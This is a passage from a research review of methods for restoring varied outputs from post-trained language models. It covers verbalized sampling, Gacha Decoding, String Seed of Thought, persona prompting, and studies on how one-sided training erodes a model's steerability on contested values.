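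Other evidence on stated probabilities is mixed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which asking for a distribution over possible answers improved calibration (how well probabilities match actual results) on several datasets but worsened it for a small Qwen model on olympiad mathematics. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), repeated sampling gave better-calibrated probabilities than asking the model to state them for GPT-4.1-mini, but worse ones for GPT-5.4-nano. A developer would have to test each model before relying on its stated probabilities.

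Training may be able to bring a model's stated and sampled distributions closer together. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample from the distributions they state. On 100 targets of kinds absent from training, this reduced a measure of excess distance by a median of 0.176 when the prompt named the valid outcomes and 0.135 when it did not. An earlier test on 20 harder targets, without named outcomes, showed almost no improvement, and the share of valid outputs fell from 64% to 40%.

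### Costs, and a case for both sides

The method needn't use much more compute than separate requests when someone wants many answers, since six calls of five produce 30 jokes. But someone who wants only one joke has to wait longer while the model generates four unused ones. Zhang and colleagues found that longer lists increased diversity but lowered quality. They also warn that less capable models may struggle to write good answers and estimate probabilities at the same time.

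Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis supports changing the training. If raters' preference for familiar text causes the loss of variety, a developer could estimate α for whole answers and subtract α log π_ref(y) from the reward, which would bring γ back to 1. They suggest reducing bias in reward models as future work. Their remedy supports recovering diversity when models are used, because it restores much of the lost variety without changing any weights. But its success doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because a list could be more varied than repeated single answers no matter what made the single answers alike.

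Verbalized sampling can also produce training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write sets of 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions, used another model to solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the questions and solutions. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It was 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, 34.3% after training on questions requested in lists, and 36.1% when the lists also included probabilities.

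## Gacha Decoding: random choices made outside the model

With verbalized sampling, a second request often produces much the same list, so the variety between lists still depends on the model's own randomness. Gacha Decoding, published by Geng and colleagues in October 2026, avoids this by having ordinary software make the random choices. The method is named after vending machines that dispense a random toy, and it is the strongest case so far for recovering diversity when a model is used.

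### One story, seven model calls

Suppose someone asks for a story about a dog. With the paper's settings for stories, the method works as follows:

1. The model names four decisions that the request leaves open, such as the setting, the dog's role, the narrator and the ending. It doesn't make any of them yet.
2. The model lists at least 32 settings, and a random number generator picks one, with the same chance for each. Say it picks ancient Rome.
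3. The model lists at least 32 roles for a dog in ancient Rome, and the generator picks again. The other two decisions go the same way, and each list has to fit everything picked so far.
4. The model proposes eight overall approaches to a story with these features, and the generator picks one.
5. In a new conversation, the model receives the request, the picks and the approach, and writes the story. If a pick conflicts with the request, the model drops the pick.

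Choosing four times from 32 options and once from eight allows about 8.4 million sequences of choices, though many lead to similar stories. Making the choices in order also brings up ideas that a general list would miss. For example, a guard dog at a gladiator school is an obvious entry in a list of dogs in ancient Rome, but might never appear in a list of ideas for dog stories.

The model needs very little randomness for this. The settings it has already listed are in its context, so it can add a different one by following the instruction. Even if it returned the same 32 settings every time, with a lighthouse at the top, only one story in 32 would take place in a lighthouse. Geng and colleagues therefore treat diversity as an instruction-following problem, and the post-training that narrows a model's answers could make this method work better.

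### Results on chat, stories and images

Geng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and three families of open models on three tasks. The first was open-ended chat, with prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection. The second was writing fiction in response to 50 requests from real users. The third was expanding a short description into a detailed prompt for an image generator, and the researchers compared the resulting images.

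They measured diversity with the Vendi score and counted only answers whose quality was at least 95% of the average for direct sampling (repeating the request) on the same prompt. For stories, they computed the score separately for eight features, such as genre and narrator, and took the average. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 answers per prompt, with the percentage of answers that met the quality threshold in brackets.

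| Method | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.84 (95) | 5.53 (80) | 2.98 (76) |
| Random string in the prompt | 2.89 (98) | 6.14 (97) | 4.07 (73) |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.10 (95) | 6.91 (47) | 3.58 (68) |
| Random personas | 5.54 (94) | 8.37 (84) | 4.63 (75) |
| Plain list | 7.87 (89) | 5.65 (19) | 6.78 (66) |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 (80) | 11.84 (98) | 10.03 (58) |

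On chat, Gacha Decoding's score is 7.1 times that of direct sampling. About 23 of its answers were as varied as 256 from prompting with random personas, which is 11.0 times fewer. The gain of up to 2.4 times given in the abstract is over the best earlier method, excluding plain lists, which the researchers class as a baseline. The gain over a plain list on chat is 1.7 times.

The quality threshold makes the diversity scores fair, but it hides how often each method produces bad answers. One chat answer in five from Gacha Decoding was invalid, compared with one in twenty from direct sampling, and on images it failed the threshold more often than any other method. This matters little to a user who generates many answers and filters them, but someone who reads only one is more likely to get a bad one. Stories were the exception, averaging 17.3 out of 20 for quality compared with 15.2 for direct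 sampling, so planning seems to have improved the writing as well as making it more varied. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, assigned all these quality scores.

Only Gacha Decoding produced second-person stories when asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, even though the researchers had told every method to vary the point of view. But the three stories printed in the paper, each from a different method, all begin with someone moving into a flat because it is cheap. The generator can vary only the features that the model lists as decisions, so the rest of the story can still follow the model's usual patterns.

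### Why software has to make the picks

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested how models make random choices themselves by asking Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. If a patrol chooses this way, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected the same server in 70% of calls and almost never inspected two of the others, so an attacker who noticed this pattern could succeed 99.9% of the time.

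Models are much better at using a random number that someone gives them. When Qwen3-32B received the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours, it multiplied the number by seven to get about 4.5 and correctly chose the fifth colour. Given such numbers, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed a statistical test for choosing digits evenly. But when Gemini wrote and ran its own code to draw random numbers, it kept getting the same results, probably because the system reset the generator to the same starting point each time.

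Geng and colleagues tested the same point by removing parts of their method. These are Vendi scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with 128 answers per prompt:

| Version | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.61 | 10.08 | 8.21 |
| Model picks from its own lists | 5.34 | 6.75 | 5.46 |
| Model decides without a list | 5.73 | 7.50 | 5.50 |
| Software picks one of several complete plans | 7.61 | 8.20 | 7.54 |
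| Software makes each pick independently | 7.96 | 8.40 | 8.09 |

When the model picked from its own lists, diversity on chat fell by half, because it tended to choose options near the middle. The result was slightly worse than with no list. The researchers conclude that every part of the method is necessary, but the evidence for making the decisions in order is weaker, since making them independently barely hurt the results on images.

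### Turning off the model's own randomness

If the variety comes from outside the model, it should remain under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, and it did. On chat, GPT-OSS-120B's score with Gacha Decoding fell only from 10.08 to 9.62, while its score with plain lists fell from 7.62 to 4.71. For another open model, Inkling, the score with Gacha Decoding stayed at 11.65. The score with persona prompting also fell very little, since the personas come from outside the model too, but it was much lower to begin with.

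Geng and colleagues also predicted that diversity would rise as models got better at following instructions. They ranked five Qwen 3.5 models, with 2 to 35 billion parameters, by their scores on an instruction-following test. Higher-scoring models gave more varied answers on all three tasks with Gacha Decoding, but less varied answers on chat and images with direct sampling. Diversity did not rise consistently with any other method.

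The trend does not clearly hold between model families. At 128 chat answers, Gacha Decoding scored 8.24 with GPT-5.5 and 11.29 with Qwen3.5-27B, although GPT-5.5 was one of the two frontier models in the study. Following instructions well may be necessary for this method but not sufficient. Models also differ in how varied their lists are, and a model that lists 24 similar options can't produce much variety even if it carries out each one faithfully.

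### Random strings instead of a menu

Gacha Decoding gives the generator a set of options to choose from. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) instead has the model itself write a random-looking string and then use it to make its choices. Geng and colleagues compared their method with a variant in which software supplies the string.

To choose between rock, paper and scissors, a model might first write a random string such as "x4Q". The standard computer codes for these characters are 120, 52 and 81, which add up to 253. Dividing by three leaves a remainder of 1, which stands for paper if rock is 0 and paper is 1, so the model plays paper. No single character has to be very random. Misaki and Akiba prove that if the characters are independent and their distribution is not too uneven, the bias in the remainder shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer. In practice, strings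 of about 24 characters worked best, and they think longer ones led to mistakes in the arithmetic.

This works well when the options and their probabilities are in the prompt. When asked to answer heads 30% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 missed the target by an average of 26 percentage points with an ordinary prompt and by 4 points when it used its own string. A real random number generator also missed by 4 points, because each test had only 100 flips.

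This method can go wrong if the model uses only part of the string. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. In 50 cases it chose between heads and tails using only the first character, and 43 of them were tails. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) also traces biased samples to repeated patterns in the strings.

Results conflict on whether String Seed of Thought makes answers to open-ended prompts more diverse. Misaki and Akiba drew eight answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1. On average, 4.70 were distinct with a prompt that asked for variety, 6.00 with a random string supplied from outside the model, and 6.19 when the model generated its own string, as in String Seed of Thought. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, drew 20 answers per prompt from GPT-5-mini and got 15.25 distinct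 answers with direct sampling but only 4.74 with String Seed of Thought.

The difference may come from how each model used the string. DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote a list of possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative prompts, it more often made a template and used the string several times to fill in the parts. This is close to Gacha Decoding, except that the random choices are made inside the model. A model that doesn't write a list or template has no obvious way to use a string like "x4Q" to choose what to write.

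Zhang, Xin and Zhong also estimated how much of the variation in a random source reaches the final answer. For Qwen3-4B on chat prompts, the share was 0.3% for random strings and 46% to 55% for short outlines that specified things such as tone and perspective. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and Misaki and Akiba had already found that their method often fails below 8 billion parameters. Still, the result helps explain why random strings had so little effect on larger models in Geng and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5.5's chat score rose only from 1.94 to 2.05.

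### Random words and personas

Meaningful text may influence an answer more than a random string does. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026), putting an unrelated random word before the prompt increased the number of different answers from a small Gemma model. Persona prompting goes further by telling the model to answer as a particular person would, with a different person for each answer.

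Geng and colleagues drew their personas at random, but personas chosen to differ from one another produce more diverse answers. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite personas and kept those furthest from the others. With a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the Vendi score for 50 chat answers was 1.39 without personas, 2.17 with random ones and 2.81 with the chosen set. If replacing random personas with such a set raised Opus 4.8's score of 5.54 by the same proportion, it would reach about 7.2, still well below Gacha Decoding's 13.12.

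A persona affects the answer only indirectly. A retired nurse and a young mechanic could both write about a modern lighthouse, but an instruction to set the story in ancient Rome rules that out.

### A pilot study in protein design

Geng and colleagues also tried their method in drug research, where variety has a practical use. Drug researchers look for proteins that bind to a chosen target, but automated methods often propose many with nearly the same shape. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,024 descriptions of possible binding proteins with each prompting method, and another model turned them into structures for eight targets. Geng and colleagues kept the designs that a third model predicted would bind well.

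Gacha Decoding gave the most varied structures among the successful designs, and its lead grew with the number of designs. For PD-1, a target in cancer treatment, it found proteins that combined helices with flat sheets, while verbalized sampling and plain lists gave only helical ones, even though the prompt explicitly allowed both types. No laboratory has tested these designs, and a predicted binding score is only a rough guide to whether a protein would work.

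### What the extra variety costs

The paper doesn't state how much compute Gacha Decoding needs, but the procedure in its appendix takes seven model calls for each story or chat answer and nine for each image prompt. Persona prompting takes one. Gacha Decoding therefore needs about 160 calls to produce the 23 answers that match 256 from random personas. That is about 11 times fewer answers, but only about 1.6 times fewer calls. The calls for each answer also have to run one after another, so the user waits longer.

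On chat, plain lists can match Gacha Decoding's variety with far fewer calls. Lists produced 32 answers per call, so 256 answers took eight calls. Gacha Decoding needed only about 55 answers to match their variety, but that means about 385 calls. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in calls, because each list call is far longer than most of Gacha Decoding's calls. The extra calls are easier to justify for stories, where only 19% of those from lists were good enough.

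Some ways of planning need fewer model calls. The version that picks one of several complete plans needs two calls per answer and kept 72% of the full method's diversity on chat. Zhang, Xin and Zhong had the model write all 20 outlines in one call and then write one answer from each. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge model rated the differences between Qwen3-4B's chat answers at 2.11 with direct sampling and 5.58 with these outlines.

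### Even picks and incomplete lists

Giving every option the same chance suits brainstorming, but it doesn't reproduce real-world proportions. If 60% of people would answer yes to a survey question and 40% no, choosing between the two answers with equal probability gives a 50–50 split. The result also depends on how the model divides up the options. If it lists ten European cities and two African ones as story settings, five-sixths of the stories will be set in Europe. Software could weight the picks if the right proportions are known, and if they aren't, the model could provide them, as gpt-4o did for Jang and colleagues.

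An idea that the model never lists cannot be chosen. The last step also fails if the model will not or cannot carry out an unusual choice, and there is some evidence that post-training weakens this ability too.

Gacha Decoding doesn't help people who send a plain request to an ordinary chatbot unless the company behind the chatbot pays for the extra calls and decides which requests need varied answers.

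### Putting the variety back into the model

Training could remove some of these drawbacks. The forum post *training language models for controlled stochasticity* describes fine-tuning models to spread their own random choices more widely. On 102 requests for things such as random names, cities and foods, the fine-tuning increased the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability by a factor of 10 to 100. A model trained this way could make at least simple random choices in a single call.

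Geng and colleagues see their approach as complementary to training. They suggest training a model to work better with the procedure, or training it on the varied answers the procedure produces. The second option would give every user more variety without extra calls. It is plausible because Skobelev and colleagues brought small models close to human levels of diversity by fine-tuning them on human answers. But later preference tuning could remove the added variety, as happened in Olmo 3's Instruct line.

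## Contested values: whether a narrowed model can still be steered

Gacha Decoding works only if the model follows whatever choice the software makes. This is easy when the choice is a story set in ancient Rome, but it may be harder when the choice is an opinion that training has taught the model not to give.

### Three aims for one question

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to handle questions on which people reasonably disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

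- Overton pluralism: a single answer covers the range of reasonable views, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access.
- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a view on request, for example by giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- Distributional pluralism: over many answers, each view appears as often as it does in a chosen population, say 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

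Only distributional pluralism requires the model's own distribution to be diverse. A model that gave the same balanced overview every time would still show several views, and the chat model that Lake and colleagues tested came close to doing this. A steerable model has to respond differently to different instructions, but it can give the same response every time to any one instruction.

Even distributional pluralism doesn't strictly require a varied model. If the model is steerable, software could choose each view at the right rate and tell the model to argue for it. The case for supplying varied viewpoints at inference therefore depends heavily on whether the model stays steerable after post-training.

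Covering several views also doesn't make a model neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more views tended to score lower on political neutrality. Developers can train for coverage directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model.

### Training toward one side

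Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how steerability changes when training favours one side of a disagreement. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural-value dimension. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The six dimensions also include individualism versus collectivism.

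For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, which makes 12 runs. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 with SFT, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They tested the models on new questions, more than half of which concerned work or family, topics left out of training.

The researchers measured each model's default with a neutral prompt. To steer the model, they used a prompt that described one side as a principle to follow without exception. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching option when steered toward each side. They also removed the options and asked for free-text answers, which another model rated from 1 to 7, with 4 neutral and 7 fully on the requested side.

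The table shows averages for Llama-3.1. The last column describes a repair that the researchers tried afterwards.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which option fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text rating when asked for the opposing side | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 |

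Under SFT, models were choosing the trained side by default on nearly every test question early in the first pass through the data. Steerability took longer to disappear, falling to 27% after 48 updates and below 1% after 1,314. Both effects were about as strong for work and family as for the topics in the training data.

The two effects were easier to tell apart with DPO. The default became almost completely one-sided at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. So a model can have a very narrow default and still follow most requests for the other side, if training doesn't push it too far from its starting point.

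With RLHF, the model chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and on 92% at β = 0.001. Steerability fell during training at every β, and fell faster when β was smaller. These figures are less reliable than the SFT ones because some RLHF models gave little probability to either answer letter. At β = 0.1, the two letters together received only 13% of the probability.

After SFT, Llama chose the trained option almost every time, even when told to follow the other side. But its free-text answers still leaned toward the requested side, with an average rating of 5.12. The 0.9% figure therefore overstates the loss for someone who asks for an essay, although the essay would probably argue the case less firmly than before.

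### A model that can't or a model that won't

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which option fits the requested view, or because it can tell but chooses the other option anyway. To separate these explanations, Dierking and colleagues described one side to the model and asked which of the two options matched it, adding that the question wasn't about the model's own preference. Performance on this matching test fell along with steerability, and on most questions where the model failed one test, it also failed the other. They conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

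The test doesn't fully separate the explanations, because a model that has learned to pick the trained option whenever it sees two options will fail both tests, whatever it knows about the other side. To pass a question on the recognition test, the model has to be right about both sides, so a model that guessed would pass about 25% of the time. A score of 11% therefore suggests a strong habit of picking the trained option. The free-text answers also suggest that the model still had some grasp of the opposing view.

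The researchers repaired the collapsed models by training them only on recognition questions, covering both sides. Steerability rose above 90% after a few updates and ended at 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. The researchers acknowledge that similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts may explain part of the gain. But free-text ratings also rose above their original level, and free-text prompts look quite different.

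The results varied across the 12 runs. In one, the default fell to 35%, so the repair undid much of the original training. In another, only 21% of the free-text answers were valid.

The effect was smaller on political survey questions from the Pew Research Center, where the two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Steerability was only 46% before training. It fell to 31% after SFT and rose to 66% after recognition training. Recognition rose from 13% to 33% during SFT while steerability fell, which counts somewhat against the idea that the two abilities are closely linked.

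### What happens to methods that give instructions

Suppose software picks each side of a question half the time and prompts the model to take that side. When steering failed in the multiple-choice tests, the models chose the trained side whichever side the prompt requested. At 27% steerability, the trained side would therefore appear in the half of the answers where it was requested and in 73% of the other half, or 86.5% overall. It would appear in more than 99% of answers at 0.9% steerability and in about 52.5% at 95% steerability, close to the intended 50%.

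With both persona prompts and lists of views, a model may name a view and then fail to argue for it. Gacha Decoding worked better with Qwen models that scored higher on instruction following, but a general score might not reveal a loss of ability that affects only the views training opposed. A developer who plans to supply viewpoints at inference should test whether the model can argue both sides of the questions that matter.

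A user can do little if the test finds a problem. More forceful wording may not help, since the steering prompt already told the model that any answer inconsistent with the principle was wrong. Recognition training helped, but it changes the model's weights, so in this case training had to restore the ability that an inference-time method needs.

### How close this is to ordinary post-training

Dierking and colleagues say that their experiment isn't meant to describe released models. Each training run made three passes through about 220 to 250 questions on a single dimension and used no other data. Ordinary post-training covers many tasks and includes a lot of training in following instructions, which probably protects steerability.

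Because real raters rarely all agree, the researchers also trained reward models on data in which 25% or 45% of the labels favoured the other side. At β = 0.001, the default was about as one-sided with the 75–25 data (93%) as with the unanimous data (92%), because the reward model had learned to prefer the majority's side on nearly every question. Even with the 55–45 data, the figure was 70%. The formula for the KL optimum predicts this amplification.

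*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of released models from three families on tasks where the model has to adapt to examples in its prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their previous ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests that also included examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons, so these models could still learn from examples in general.

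This loss is milder than the one in the controlled experiment. On World Values Survey answers, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% before instruction tuning to 40.4% after. Its calibration worsened more, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rising from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points. Inferring someone's views from examples also differs from obeying an explicit instruction to argue for a view. Both studies find that post-training can reduce steerability, but it remains unclear how often a released model fails to take a side when a user plainly asks it to.

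### Giving each view a target share

Recognition training leaves the default narrow. Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective for developers who want the default itself to vary. The developer chooses a target share q(s) for each view s. Let p(s) be the share of the model's answers that express that view. Training then maximises the standard objective minus a second penalty, with weight λ:

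J(π) − λ KL(p‖q)

Up to a constant, J(π) equals −β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the standard optimum. The new penalty depends only on how often each view appears, so the best model keeps π*'s relative probabilities among answers that express the same view. If p*(s) is the share of view s under π*, the remaining task is to minimise

β KL(p‖p*) + λ KL(p‖q)

The solution is a geometric mixture of the two distributions:

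p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(β/(β+λ)) × q(s)^(λ/(β+λ))

Suppose the standard optimum would express one view 95% of the time and the other 5%, and the developer wants an even split. If λ equals β, both exponents are 0.5. The square root of 0.95 × 0.5 is 0.689, and the square root of 0.05 × 0.5 is 0.158. Scaling these to sum to 100% gives about 81% and 19%. A larger λ would bring the shares closer to 50–50.

The second penalty also limits the effect of a small β. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.1 between two equally likely stories produced odds of about 10^43 to one at β = 0.001. If the stories express different views, an even target with λ = 0.1 reduces the odds to 2.7 to one. But λ has to be large enough relative to the reward gap. At λ = 0.001, the odds would still be about 5 × 10^21 to one.

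Nobody can compute the shares exactly in practice, so the researchers' method, stance-distribution matching, estimates them from recent answers. One language model decides whether a prompt touches the chosen dimension, and another rates each answer's stance from 1 to 7. The method keeps a running count of recent stances and gives each answer a bonus of λ log(q/p), where q is the target share for its stance and p is the recent share. If a stance should make up 25% of answers but has recently made up 10%, each answer that takes it earns a bonus of 0.92 at λ = 1.

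The count pools all the relevant prompts, so a model could meet an even target by always taking one side on school discipline and always the other on office hierarchy. Dierking and colleagues consider this the more natural aim, since it doesn't require a model to change its stance when someone repeats a request. But the method can also succeed even if the answers to a single prompt never vary, and a minority view on a particular question might never appear.

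They tested the method in two runs, each rewarding one side of one dimension and setting a target distribution for another. In the first run, the rewarded side's share of default choices rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The weights were β = 0.01 and λ = 1, so the ideal solution for a single prompt would put an exponent of 0.99 on the target, but the trained models fell well short of matching it. The researchers leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

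### Taking the shares from raters

A developer who doesn't want to choose the shares could take them from human preferences. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, a model trained only to maximise reward will always give the first. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. Its objective, preference matching, adds the model's entropy to the reward with a weight of 1 and drops the reference model. The optimal model gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(R(y)), which reproduces the raters' odds. This is Slocum and colleagues' objective with α = 1 and no cross-entropy term.

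Without a reference model, the small OPT-1.3B model produced unnatural text. Its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The reward model doesn't reliably score meaningless strings low enough to offset their number. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the entropy term to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model and use a KL penalty for the rest.

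To test this version, they compared the models' relative probabilities for pairs of answers with those implied by the reward model. The divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the Llama model's answers grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254, and its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. So the method matched preferences better on pairs of answers, but it did not make the Llama model's output more varied by the paper's own measure.

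Preferences between answers are also an imperfect guide to how common a view is. Raters may prefer the better-written of two essays even if they disagree with it. Xiao and colleagues also do not intend the method for questions with a single correct answer.

### Training a model to be steerable

Spectrum Tuning trains directly for both varied output and steerability. It fine-tunes a base model on more than 40 sources of naturally varied data, such as survey answers, poems in a given format and random draws. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several example outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. It must predict the first output from little more than the description, so it does best by spreading probability over everything that fits. Its predictions of later outputs improve when it adapts to the earlier examples.

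The table shows averages over Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The first two rows show the number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts on tasks where a program can check the answers. The last row shows the distance between the model's distribution and a known target, usually people's answers, so lower is better.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
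|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Distinct valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Distance from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Most of the new models' advantage over their base models comes from being able to do the tasks without examples, and the gap is small once the base model has three examples. On steerability tasks from sources absent from training, the new models usually matched their base models and sometimes beat them.

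But they are not good chatbots. They generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard capability tests and often ignored requests such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat answer and covering a whole distribution of answers may conflict so much that developers need separate models. A company could then use one model for survey simulation and another for ordinary advice.

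### The case for a fixed default

People who ask for advice usually see one answer. If a model drew its stance at random, two people with the same problem, or one person asking on different days, could get opposite recommendations without knowing that the stance was random. Dierking and colleagues regard a narrow default as a useful fallback, as long as the model adapts when it learns more. For example, an assistant can suggest recipes with meat by default and switch to vegan ones when the user says they are vegan.

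Predictability matters even more for safety, because a developer can't easily vouch for behaviour that changes from one sample to the next. Sorensen and colleagues also point out in their roadmap that a model that reproduced a population's views in proportion would reproduce the harmful ones too. Steerability carries a similar risk, because a model that adopts any view on request will also write hate speech on request. Some training is therefore meant to stop users from steering the model towards certain views. The roadmap recommends steerability within an acceptable range, but someone has to define that range.

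Developers don't have to ignore disagreement during training to make a model safe, though. A model can learn from varied judgements and still behave consistently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that preserving disagreement among raters reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's verdict.

Setting target shares also requires deciding whose views to count. A general chatbot has no obvious reference population, and for many open-ended questions nobody has measured how common each view is. An even split gives a view held by 5% of people as much space as one held by 95%, so it may not be as neutral as it looks. Wu and Bodhwani note that a concentrated distribution may be entirely appropriate where nearly everyone agrees.

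A model can reproduce the right overall shares and still make large errors about the groups within a population. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and option A is preferred by 80% of one and 20% of the other. A model that reversed the two groups' preferences would match the overall 50–50 split but would misrepresent both groups whenever someone asked about them separately.

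A fixed default doesn't avoid these choices, since always giving one view amounts to a target of 100% for that view. Such a default is easier to defend because users can override it, but this option protects them only if they know to ask for another view and the model can still argue for it.
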